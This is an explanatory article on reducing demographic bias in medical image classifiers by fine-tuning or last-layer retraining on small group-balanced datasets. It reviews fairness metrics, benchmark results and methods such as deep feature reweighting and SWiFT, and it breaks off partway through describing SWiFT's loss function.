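# Fine-tuning on a small group-balanced dataset to reduce bias: how much data it takes and when the gains fail to transfer

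## How a model trained on skewed images comes to work worse for some patients

Fine-tuning on a small group-balanced dataset is a way to correct a medical image classifier after its initial training. The classifier scores how likely a disease is from an image, such as a photograph of a mole or a chest X-ray. When most of its training images came from one kind of patient, it often makes more mistakes on the others. Engineers then collect a much smaller set of images, with equal numbers from each patient group, and train the classifier a little further on that set. This costs little and does not require the original training images. Researchers disagree about how well it works and how far the improvement carries over to other data.

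A group here means the patients who share a demographic attribute, such as darker skin or age over 65. Skin-cancer classifiers show the problem clearly. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, pooled six studies that reported results by skin type. They compared the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one (guessing gives 0.5). It was 0.89 for lighter skin and 0.82 for darker skin. Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, tested leading classifiers on a new and more diverse set of images, and the AUC fell 29 to 40 percent below the original results. Part of that fall was due to uncommon diseases in the new set rather than skin tone. For chest X-rays, the systematic review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites repeated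 findings that sensitivity and underdiagnosis differ between groups.

### What ordinary training rewards

These classifiers are neural networks: long chains of simple calculations whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training software runs a batch of images through the network, compares the scores with the recorded diagnoses, and computes a penalty, the loss, that grows with the error. It then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the average loss, and moves on to the next batch. One pass over the whole dataset is an epoch. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, write the goal of this procedure, empirical risk minimisation, as

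$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{train}}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its diagnosis and $\ell$ for the loss. The expectation is a plain average over the training images, whoever the patients are.

In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 patients with one image each, 80 of the 800 patients with lighter skin have melanoma, as do 20 of the 200 with darker skin. Each combination of group and diagnosis is a cell. The cell of darker-skinned patients with melanoma holds 2% of the images, so it has a 2% weight in the average loss. If a change to the model's weights lowers the loss by 0.01 on each of the 720 lighter-skinned patients without melanoma and raises it by 0.3 on each of the 20 darker-skinned patients with melanoma, training makes the change, because the decreases add up to 7.2 and the increases to only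 6.

Large networks can often avoid this trade-off during training because they have enough weights to fit nearly every image, including those in rare cells. But the network still does badly on new patients in the rare cell, because it learned from only 20 examples of melanoma on darker skin, compared with 80 on lighter skin.

### Core features and bias features

The network extracts a set of features from an image. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SWiFT*, divide these into core features, which bear on the disease, and bias features, which are associated with something else, such as skin tone. They mapped which regions of an image drove the output of a standard melanoma classifier and found that, on darker skin, it responded heavily to the skin and too little to the lesion. These heat maps show only a few chosen images, so they illustrate the distinction more than they prove it.

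Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give it a sharper form. They split the image into $X_Z$, the structures that the disease causes, and $X_A$, the features that carry information about the patient's group. A dataset is unbiased if, for anyone who already knows $X_Z$, learning $X_A$ adds nothing to the prediction of the diagnosis $y$:

$$p(y \mid x_Z) = p(y \mid x_Z, x_A)$$

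Medical images contain plenty of $X_A$. Classifiers that Jones and Glocker trained to predict a patient's age, race or sex from chest X-rays reached AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99, and a classifier for lighter or darker skin reached 0.89 on skin images. A diagnostic network does not necessarily rely on $X_A$, however. Doing so helps lower the average loss only when $X_A$ correlates with the recorded diagnosis in the training data.

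This can happen in several ways. Unequal access to healthcare can make a disease more common in one group. Inconsistent referral policies can mean that patients in one place are scanned at a later stage of the disease, so the same diagnosis looks different. The labels may also differ in quality. Jones and Glocker give the example of a language model that derives diagnoses from radiology reports less accurately in some languages than in others.

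### Too few examples, or a false link

Two different faults can produce the same gap between groups. The training data may hold too few images of a group, or they may contain a false link between a diagnosis and something that has no bearing on it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate the two by rewriting the classifier's prediction with Bayes' theorem, for an image with core features $x_{core}$ and an attribute $a$:

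$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{core}\mid y)}{P(x_{core})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{core})}{P(a\mid x_{core})}\cdot P(y)$$

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, and the last is how common the diagnosis is. A false link enters through the middle factor. If the attribute appears more often with the disease than without it, this factor exceeds 1, and the attribute alone pushes the prediction towards disease. If the attribute and diagnosis are independent, the factor is 1 and has no effect. This is true of the 1,000 patients above, since 10% of each group have melanoma. The model has no false link to learn from them, so any harm to the darker-skinned patients must come from scarcity.

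The best evidence that a model works worse for patients who are scarce in its training data comes from Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained networks to recognise 14 chest diseases from X-rays, varied the share of women in the training set from 0 to 100% in steps of 25, and kept the number of images per disease equal between the sexes. Even at a 25/75 mix, the scarcer sex had a significantly lower average AUC than under an even mix. The even mix worked about as well for men as an all-male training set of the same size, and about as well for women as an all-female one.

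Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024) created the false link deliberately in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*. They generated 2,002 synthetic brain scans, some with a "disease" that deformed one region, and added a harmless deformation nearby to 70% of the diseased scans and 30% of the healthy ones. Half of all scans therefore had the harmless feature, so the middle factor for disease is about 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, where the core features give no guidance. The trained network detected disease in 94% of the diseased scans with the feature and 74% of those without it. It also wrongly flagged 27% of the healthy scans with the feature and 8% of those without it. Overall accuracy was 88%, slightly higher than when no scans had the feature, so it would not have revealed the problem.

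The faults are harder to tell apart in real data. Classifiers for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, do better on one sex than the other, and representation in the training data alone does not seem to explain the gap. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, found that on one X-ray collection classifiers did better on men even when trained only on women, while on another they did better on women. Cropping out the breasts, which can obscure the lungs, did not close the gap.

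*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) then traced most of the difference in AUC between men and women to chest drains. A drain is the standard treatment for pneumothorax, so a network can score well by detecting the tube, and drains were unevenly distributed between the sexes. In one collection, 49.5% of men with the disease had a drain, compared with 42.8% of women. When the researchers equalised drains between the sexes in the test images, the difference in AUC was no longer significant. They did not investigate differences in accompanying diseases, so drains may not be the whole explanation.

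The right remedy depends on what causes the gap. Stanley and colleagues reweighted their synthetic scans so that group and disease no longer went together, and the gaps fell below one percentage point. This worked because the group was itself the misleading feature. In the X-rays, the misleading feature was the chest drain, and Alloula and colleagues recount that resampling by sex did not narrow the pneumothorax gap because it left the link between drains and pneumothorax in place. They conclude that a gap between two groups is not by itself a reason to balance on those groups.

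### Four ways to measure the gap

Suppose a classifier gives the following results for the 1,000 patients.

| | Lighter skin (800) | Darker skin (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with melanoma | 80 | 20 |
| Melanomas found | 64 | 12 |
| True positive rate (sensitivity) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Patients without melanoma | 720 | 180 |
| False alarms | 72 | 27 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Share with a positive result | 0.170 | 0.195 |

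The statistical parity difference (SPD) compares only the last row, which shows how often each group gets a positive result, right or wrong. It is 0.025, close to parity, even though the classifier misses 8 of the 20 melanomas on darker skin, twice the rate on lighter skin, and the gap in sensitivity is 0.20. The SPD is small because extra false alarms among darker-skinned patients offset the missed melanomas in the count of positive results. If a disease is more common in one group, even a perfect classifier has an SPD above zero.

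The equalised odds gap (EOdds) instead measures how error rates differ between groups. It combines the difference in true positive rates, here 0.20, and the difference in false positive rates, here 0.05, into one number. Papers combine them differently, so the same classifier can have an EOdds of 0.25 (the sum), 0.125 (the average) or 0.20 (the larger of the two). Yan and colleagues add the two gaps in the fairness term they use in training. The term in *BMFT* (Xue, Yan and colleagues, 2024) contains only the true positive gap, while Stanley and colleagues report the two gaps separately. An EOdds of 0.10 in one paper may therefore be a larger or smaller disparity than 0.10 in another.

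Some bias measures also depend on which class is called "positive". Yan and colleagues code melanoma as the negative class. This swaps the two gaps, so their sum stays the same. But a measure that used only the true positive gap would fall from 0.20 to 0.05 in the example, because it would now describe how well the classifier recognises harmless lesions.

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the cell where the model does worst. In the example it is 0.60, for darker-skinned patients with melanoma, while overall accuracy is 0.877. The name comes from machine-learning papers such as *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), which use "group" to mean a cell, or combination of class and attribute.

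AUC cannot be calculated from the table because it requires the underlying scores. It measures how well those scores rank patients across all possible cut-offs, so two groups with the same AUC can still have different sensitivities at the cut-off a clinic uses. SPD and EOdds measure differences between groups, so they can improve even when the model only gets worse for one group. For example, cutting the true positive rate for lighter-skinned patients to 0.60 would remove the sensitivity gap without finding any more melanomas. This is known as levelling down.

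### Fine-tuning and the balanced set

The source model is the finished classifier that someone wants to correct. Fine-tuning starts from its weights and continues training on new images. It may change all the weights or refit only the final linear layer, which is called last-layer retraining.

An epoch of fine-tuning involves far fewer weight updates than an epoch of the original training. Yan and colleagues trained on 45,489 skin images in batches of 128, or about 355 updates per epoch. An epoch on their balanced set of roughly 3,600 images takes about 28 updates.

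Xue and colleagues point out that access to the original medical training data is often restricted once a model is in use, which makes it hard to retrain the model on better data. A hospital that buys a classifier may get the weights but not the training records, which belong to other hospitals' patients. It needs the weights to fine-tune the model, which it couldn't do with a service that only returns scores.

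Yan and colleagues and Xue and colleagues build the balanced set in the same way:

1. Keep every image from the smallest group.
2. Draw a random subsample of the other group, of the same size and with the same share of diseased cases.

With the 1,000 patients, this method keeps all 200 with darker skin and draws 180 healthy and 20 diseased patients from the 800 with lighter skin. Darker-skinned patients with melanoma then account for 5% of the average loss, up from 2%. Melanoma remains rare, at 10% of each group. Xue and colleagues kept the proportion of diseased patients equal across groups rather than using equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients, which would have shrunk the set too far. Both teams instead give errors on the rarer diagnosis more weight in the loss.

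The recipe balances the groups only by discarding images of the larger one. From 11,374 held-out skin images, Yan and colleagues kept about 11,000 when they balanced by sex, but only about 3,600 when they balanced by skin tone. The recipe also requires a group label for every image. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, only 2.1% of the images in an assessment of skin datasets had a label for skin type.

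### The image collections

Most of the experiments draw on the same eight public collections. The skin images are dermoscope images, clinical photographs, or smartphone pictures. A dermoscope is a handheld magnifier with its own light, and its images show a lesion enlarged. Clinical photographs show the skin without such magnification.

| Collection | Kind of image | Images | Patients and labels |
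|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC | Dermoscope | 56,863 in the pooled 2017–2020 challenges | Mostly lighter skin; the usual training set |
| Fitzpatrick-17k | Clinical photographs | 16,577 | Six skin types |
| DDI (Diverse Dermatology Images) | Clinical photographs | 656 | Pathology-confirmed; three skin-type groups |
| PAD-UFES-20 | Smartphone pictures | 2,298 | Sex and skin type; very few patients with darker skin |
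| Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy | Dermoscope | 1,011 | Sex, but not skin tone |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | 377,110 | Age and sex; often the training set |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 224,316 | 65,240 patients, about 60% male |
| NIH ChestX-ray (ChestX-ray8 or 14) | Chest X-rays | 112,120 | 30,805 patients; 56.5% of images from men |

ISIC is the largest archive of dermoscope images with tissue-confirmed diagnoses, according to *DermAI* (2025). When a model trained on it is tested on Fitzpatrick-17k or DDI, both the mix of patients and the kind of image change. The skin-type labels also have weaknesses. Researchers added Fitzpatrick-17k's labels by hand to existing atlas images, and the Fitzpatrick scale was never meant as a general measure of skin tone. DDI is balanced across its three groups, but *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets* warns that each group combines skin types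 that may not be equally represented.

Some of the test sets contain few images of darker skin. Xue and colleagues used 1,495 of the PAD-UFES-20 images, of which 52 were malignant. There were 19 lighter-skinned images for every darker-skinned one, so only about 75 showed darker skin, and any estimate of sensitivity for that group would probably depend on a handful of cancers.

The X-ray collections are large enough, but software extracted the diagnoses in NIH ChestX-ray and CheXpert from written radiology reports. Weng and colleagues found signs that many images labeled "no finding" do show disease, more often in the NIH collection than in CheXpert. The test labels contain the same errors, so part of a measured gap between patient groups may arise because the software misread some groups' reports more often than others'.

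## The view that a small balanced set is enough

Some researchers think a small balanced dataset is enough to correct a biased classifier. They argue that ordinary training has already taught the network the core features, including those it needs for the patients it diagnoses badly, but that its last layer gives the bias features too much weight when it combines the features into a score. If so, a hospital whose classifier diagnoses melanoma poorly on darker skin only has to correct the weights in that layer, which should take far fewer images than teaching the network new features.

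Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) made the best-known case for this view in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the birds appear against the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. A network trained on these images reached 73.8% accuracy in its worst cell, but 93.7% when the birds were shown on plain grey. A network trained on data with no link between bird and background did only slightly better on the grey images, at 94.7%. A third network, trained with no mismatched images at all, scored 38.4% in its worst cell on the ordinary test images and 94% on grey. The networks trained on mostly or entirely matching backgrounds could therefore recognise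 the birds, but the backgrounds had more influence on their predictions.

The networks had started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, so they may have had useful bird features before they saw Waterbirds. A second experiment started from random weights. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and something harder to classify in its bottom half: a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. The bottom half determined the label, and the top digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images, depending on the version of the dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal features, using balanced images, to see whether it could identify what was in the bottom half.

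At 95% and 99% it did so almost as well as a network trained on the bottom halves alone. At 100% the results were mixed. For the 7s and 9s, the linear classifier reached 99% accuracy, compared with 92% for a control fitted to the features of a network trained only on the top digits. For clothes and vehicles, it did about as well as the control, which reached 92% and 61% respectively. A network may learn nothing about a difficult core feature if an easier feature always predicts the label during training.

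### Refitting the last layer

The last layer of a network computes a weighted sum. If $z_1(x), \dots, z_d(x)$ are the features of image $x$, the score is

$$s(x) = w_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j\, z_j(x)$$

and a positive score means disease. Kirichenko and colleagues call their form of last-layer retraining deep feature reweighting. It works as follows:

1. Run the balanced images through the finished network and record their features.
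2. Discard the old weights $w_j$ and fit new ones by logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights that pushes many of them to zero.
3. Repeat this on ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.

The fitting takes minutes even with a million images. It works best on images that the network did not see in training.

Deep feature reweighting requires a stricter balance than the recipe used for the skin images. It uses equal numbers of images from every combination of group and diagnosis, so if the diagnosis is either disease or no disease, half the images show disease, however rare it is in the clinic.

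### A worked example with two features

Suppose that half the patients in a training set have a disease, and that the network extracts only two features. The core feature $c$ is $+1$ if the lesion looks malignant and $-1$ if it does not, and it agrees with the diagnosis in 85% of patients. The bias feature $b$, also $+1$ or $-1$, agrees with the diagnosis in 95%. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the two features are independent. Bayes' theorem then gives the log-odds of disease as a sum:

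$$\ln\frac{P(\text{disease}\mid c,b)}{P(\text{healthy}\mid c,b)} = c\,\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} + b\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 1.73\,c + 2.94\,b$$

Logistic regression on a large training set would find these weights. Whenever the features conflict, the bias feature determines the prediction, because its weight (2.94) is larger than the core feature's (1.73). The core feature changes only the model's confidence.

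Refitting the two weights on a set in which the bias feature agrees with the diagnosis half the time reduces the bias feature's weight to $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$. The core feature keeps its weight of 1.73, so the model's prediction now depends only on the core feature.

| Cell | Share of training set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, $b=+1$ | 47.5% | 100% | 85% |
| Disease, $b=-1$ | 2.5% | 0% | 85% |
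| Healthy, $b=+1$ | 2.5% | 0% | 85% |
| Healthy, $b=-1$ | 47.5% | 100% | 85% |
| All patients | 100% | 95% | 85% |

The refit raises accuracy in the two small cells and lowers it in the large ones. Average accuracy falls by ten points on patients who resemble the training set, because the bias feature predicted the disease well in that population. In a hospital where the bias feature had no link with the disease, average accuracy would rise from 50% to 85%.

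Equal head counts do not break the link. Let $b$ stand for the patient's group, and take 1,000 patients with the proportions in the table. Each group already has 500 members, yet 475 patients in one group have the disease and only 25 in the other. If $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the shares of diseased patients in the two groups, the weight on group is

$$w_b = \frac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{s_1}{1-s_1}-\ln\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\right]$$

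The weight does not depend on the sizes of the groups, so equalizing them helps only when a group has too few examples. With shares of 0.95 and 0.05, the weight is 2.94. A set with 100 patients from each group still gives a weight of 0.90 if 40 patients in one group and 10 in the other are diseased. The weight is zero for the earlier set of 800 lighter-skinned and 200 darker-skinned patients, because 10% of each group is diseased.

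The formula also shows a side effect of using equal cells. If only 10% of a clinic's patients have the disease, the intercept $w_0$ should include $\ln(0.1/0.9)$, or $-2.20$. A layer fitted to a set in which half the patients have the disease leaves this out, so its scores are 2.20 too high for that clinic. It will detect more cases and raise more false alarms in every group until someone adjusts the cut-off.

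### Results on the standard benchmarks

Kirichenko and colleagues tested deep feature reweighting on two image benchmarks and two text benchmarks. The averages in the table weight each group by its share of the training data.

| Benchmark | Task | Bias feature | Worst cell, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
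| CelebA | Blond or not, in celebrity photographs | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate: contradiction, entailment or neither | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Toxic or harmless online comment | Mention of a demographic identity | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

As in the worked example, the worst cell improved and the average fell. The results were close to those of group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). That method trains the whole network to minimise the loss in its worst cell, and it needs a group label for every training example. Group DRO did 1.5 points worse on Waterbirds and 3 points better on MultiNLI, with smaller differences on the other two datasets.

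The size of the gain depends on the starting point. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* reports 79.7% in the worst cell of CelebA for ordinary training, compared with 46.9% in the table. The researchers tried 50 combinations of training settings and kept the model with the highest worst-cell accuracy on a validation set. Against that baseline, last-layer retraining gains about 9 points instead of 41. But this kind of tuning also requires group labels. When the researchers chose models by average accuracy instead, worst-cell accuracy under ordinary training fell by an average of 15.6 points across the four benchmarks. Someone with a small labelled set can therefore get much of the benefit by using it to choose a model, but only if they can still retrain.

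In the same paper, the researchers also discarded images until every cell was as small as the smallest, then trained the whole network on the rest. On Waterbirds this left 224 images, 56 per cell, and accuracy on the worst cell was 89.1%, compared with 85.5% for ordinary training on all 4,795 images. Averaged over the four benchmarks, worst-cell accuracy was 78.8% for the balanced subsets, 73.5% for ordinary training and 80.5% for group DRO. The networks were again pretrained on large general datasets, so they did not have to learn every feature from the 224 images.

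Discarding images was safer than showing the rare ones more often. Turning off early stopping and strong penalties on large weights lowered worst-cell accuracy by only 1.5 points when images were discarded, but by 12 points when rare cells were resampled more often. A network that sees the same few images repeatedly can memorise them without learning anything that carries over to new ones.

### From false links to fairness

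Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, applied the idea to fairness between demographic groups. They addressed a known problem with large networks, where adding a fairness term to the loss can make a model fair only on its training images. They trained a whole network on CelebA with a penalty on the equalised odds gap, which they define as the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates between groups. The gap was 0.000 on the training images and 0.499 on the test images. Refitting only the last layer adjusts far fewer weights, so the model has less capacity to overfit.

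The researchers first checked whether the network had learned the core feature. A network trained on CelebA correctly classified only 26.8% of the images in its worst cell. The researchers cut the hair out of 29,300 training images, placed it on a grey background, and refitted the last layer on 428 of these pictures, 107 per cell. Worst-cell accuracy on the remaining hair pictures was 86.3%, slightly higher than the 82.7% for a network trained on balanced data from the start. The images came from the network's own training set, so this is weaker evidence than a test on new faces, but the network had clearly learned usable hair features.

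The main experiment used balanced sets of 6,276 images from CelebA and 9,908 from UTKFace, another face collection. The UTKFace task was to distinguish people aged 35 or under from older people. The experiment compared four ways of refitting the last layer.

| Refit on | CelebA: gap | CelebA: accuracy | UTKFace: gap | UTKFace: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced validation images | 0.327 | 0.913 | 0.152 | 0.793 |
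| Unbalanced validation images, with a fairness term in the loss | 0.153 | 0.901 | 0.140 | 0.793 |
| Balanced set | 0.207 | 0.908 | 0.104 | 0.797 |
| Balanced set, with a fairness term in the loss | 0.107 | 0.892 | 0.026 | 0.781 |

Balance alone was not enough to close the gap. It removed about a third of it, with almost no loss of accuracy. Adding the fairness term to the balanced set removed much of the rest and lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points. When applied to the unbalanced images, the fairness term narrowed the gap more than balance alone did on CelebA, but less on UTKFace.

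A small balanced set may work better than it did in this experiment, though. To get 1,569 images per cell from CelebA, Mao and colleagues had to use every image of a blond man in the training and validation sets, and the network had already trained on 1,387 of them. A network's features tend to look cleaner for images it has trained on than for new ones. The gap was 0.100 on the balanced set and twice that on the test images, which fits the earlier finding that reused training images make a poor balanced set.

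### Why retraining helps

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, reported that group balance is not always needed when retraining the last layer. They balanced the classes but left the groups within each class as uneven as before. Worst-group accuracy matched that of a model retrained on group-balanced data on Waterbirds (92.6% against 92.4%) and was nearly as high on CivilComments (80.4% against 81.8%). It was much lower on CelebA (73.7% against 87.0%) and MultiNLI (64.7% against 70.8%).

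They also split a training set in two, trained the network on one part and retrained its last layer on the other. This improved worst-cell accuracy by up to 17% compared with class-balanced training on all the data. They called it a "free lunch" because it required no extra images or labels.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tried to explain this result but overturned it. Their first hypothesis involved neural collapse, in which long training draws the features of all images in a class towards a single point, the class mean. Because most images in a class come from the majority group, the mean would lie close to them, and a boundary drawn between such means would work poorly for the minority group. The features of new images do not collapse this way, so retraining on them might find a better boundary, one that leaves the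 widest possible margin between the classes.

The experiments did not support this. Hill and colleagues measured the spread of features within classes relative to the spread between them:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_A\Sigma_R^{\dagger}\right)$$

Here $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_A$ is the covariance within classes and $\Sigma_R^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the covariance between them. Under neural collapse the measure goes to zero. On all four benchmarks the measure dropped in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The second half of the hypothesis also failed. After ten times the usual number of steps, the retrained layer had still not reached the widest-margin boundary, and a cell's margin was a poor predictor of its accuracy.

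Hill and colleagues then varied the group ratio, which is the number of minority examples divided by the number of majority examples within a class, so 1.0 means equal groups. They set it to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, separately for the original training and for the retraining, and kept the total amount of data constant at each stage. To make the comparison fair, they added the held-out images to the training data of the models that were not retrained.

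Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was worse balanced. A model retrained at a given ratio had about the same worst-cell accuracy as a model trained at that ratio from the start. The match was closest on CivilComments, where the correlation between the two accuracies was above 0.99 at every ratio, and weakest on CelebA, where it ranged from 0.35 to 0.93. Each result is based on three runs. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the work on the two image benchmarks with a transformer, a different type of network.

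The two-feature example predicts this. If the group ratio in the refitting set is $r$, the weight on the bias feature is $\ln(1/r)$, whatever the original training set looked like. The weight is 3.00 at $r = 0.05$, 2.30 at 0.1, 1.61 at 0.2 and 0.69 at 0.5. The core feature has a weight of 1.73, so it starts to outweigh the bias feature at a ratio between 0.1 and 0.2. A set therefore need not be perfectly balanced to help. However, a hospital that retrains the last layer on its own skewed records can restore a false link that the model had lost.

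In the experiments behind the "free lunch" result, LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes in the original training by drawing rare examples more often. On CelebA and CivilComments this lowers worst-cell accuracy, so retraining had a weak model to improve on. On Waterbirds their held-out images came from the validation set, in which each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water. When Hill and colleagues balanced the classes at neither stage, they found that retraining at an unchanged group ratio either made no clear difference or did harm.

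More balance is generally better, but on MultiNLI worst-cell accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues attribute this to the data, for which the best mix contains more of the majority groups than of the minority. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* offers a likely reason. Only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation word, so a network cannot rely on that shortcut alone and has to learn other features. Equalising the six cells by discarding examples leaves roughly 9,000 of 206,000 pairs, a large loss of data to remove a mild false link. Group DRO, which keeps all the data, reached 78.0% in the worst cell, compared with 68.9% for the balanced subset. A medical dataset in which few images contain the misleading feature might behave the same way.

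Hill and colleagues leave open the central assumption that ordinary training learns the core features alongside the misleading ones. Nobody has yet given a substantial theoretical reason why it should.

### When the core features are missing or mixed

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested that assumption on skin images from the ISIC archive, after reproducing the Waterbirds result by raising worst-group accuracy from 72.9% to 92.6%. Nearly half of the benign lesions in their ISIC selection had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, and no malignant lesion did. To create the missing group, they pasted patches into 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. They then refitted the last layer on a balanced set of at most 240 images.

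| Cell | Source model | After last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Average | 90.1% | 87.4% |

The worst cell gained 21 points, but that cell contains no patches, and the benign lesions without patches lost 17. This looks more like a change of cut-off than the removal of a false link. Only 12% of the training images were malignant, compared with half of the balanced set, and that difference alone moves the log-odds about 2.0 towards malignancy. The source model also recognised malignant lesions equally well with and without a patch, so the patches had not been causing it to miss cancers. After retraining, it was much more accurate on lesions with patches than on those without, in both classes, which would not happen if it ignored the patches.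 Perhaps the new layer had partly learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

Le and colleagues also looked at individual neurons, each of which supplies one feature to the last layer. Some responded to the lesion, and others to the patch or to irrelevant areas such as the edge of the image. Retraining gave zero weight to 96% of the neurons, including many of the irrelevant ones. But some of the neurons it kept responded to the lesion only when there was no patch, and to the patch when there was one. The researchers could not tell whether logistic regression had selected poor features or the network lacked adequate core features. They add that the activation maps, which show what each neuron responds to, may be inaccurate.

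The two-feature example shows how much harm mixing can do. Suppose the network supplies only the sum $h = c + b$ of the core and bias features. When the features conflict, $h$ is zero and the model can only guess. After a balanced refit, accuracy is 92.5% in the cells where the bias feature matches the diagnosis and 42.5% where it does not, and the latter is half of what the core feature alone would give. No weight on $h$ can change this. But if a second neuron carries only $b$, the last layer can subtract it and recover $c$ exactly. A mixed neuron is therefore harmless if some combination of neurons isolates the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues' linear classifiers test for such combinations, which pictures of single neurons cannot reveal.

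In practice the separation is often incomplete. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) used images with a digit in one half and an object, such as a vehicle or animal, in the other. They swapped one half at a time for the same half of another image and measured how much the model's output changed. The object, which was the core feature, accounted for 69.9% of the change in the source model and 81.6% after last-layer retraining, compared with 95.6% in a model trained on data where the digit carried no information.

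Chew and Wang trace the mixing to a standard step just before the last layer, where each feature is averaged over the whole image. A single feature map often responds to the object in one place and to the digit in another, and averaging merges the two responses. They replaced this average with one that gives more weight to relevant places, and trained the new module together with the last layer on the balanced set. The object's share rose to 95.2%. When they retrained the last convolutional layer as well, which changes more weights, the share was only 85.7%.

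The remedy depends on the two features being in different parts of the image. When the misleading feature was the colour of the digit to be recognised, the new module did no better than ordinary last-layer retraining. A chest drain or a coloured patch is usually separate from the feature of interest, but skin tone affects the appearance of the lesion as well as the skin around it, so this method would probably help less with skin tone.

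Chew and Wang's results also suggest that the success on Waterbirds depends heavily on ImageNet pretraining. When they trained a smaller network from random weights, last-layer retraining raised its accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds only from 67.4% to 73.3%.

Some of the shortfall may come from the way the last layer is fitted. A balanced set often has fewer images than the network has features, so many weightings fit it perfectly, and the penalty on large weights determines which one is chosen. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that this penalty makes the fit rely more on features that vary widely. If the bias feature varies five times as much as the core feature, it needs a fifth of the weight to have the same influence, and a penalty on squared weights is then 25 times smaller.

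Whitening removes this advantage by transforming the features to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. Holstege and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which a bias feature on this larger scale matched the label 90% of the time. Ordinary logistic regression relied on the bias feature and used noise features to memorise the exceptions. After whitening, it was almost perfectly accurate in every cell, provided there were fewer noise features than cases. Whitening requires no group labels, and it improved deep feature reweighting when the researchers combined the two.

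## The view that balance must be joined to a method that steers the training

Yan and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh want to correct a network's earlier layers as well as its last one, because the earlier layers often mix core and bias features. They argue that balanced data alone will not do this, because a network that has learned a strong false link can keep using it even when it no longer helps on the new images. They also warn against letting fine-tuning change every weight freely. With millions of weights and only a few thousand balanced images, the network can overfit those images and lose core features it learned from the large training set.

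Their remedy, a form of guided fine-tuning, adds a fairness term to the loss so that training directly reduces the gap between groups, and it limits how far each weight can move. The group published the method in 2024 as BMFT (Bias-based Weight Masking Fine-Tuning) and a revised version in 2025 as SWiFT (Soft-Mask Weight Fine-Tuning).

### How SWiFT works

SWiFT treats the network as a feature extractor followed by a classification head, which turns the features into a score. It estimates how much each weight matters for the diagnosis and how much for the gap between groups. It then retrains the extractor, followed by the head, on the same balanced set.

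The diagnostic part of the loss is a weighted cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WBCE}} = -\sum_i\left[\frac{N_n}{N_n+N_p}\,y_i\log p_i+\frac{N_p}{N_n+N_p}\,(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$$

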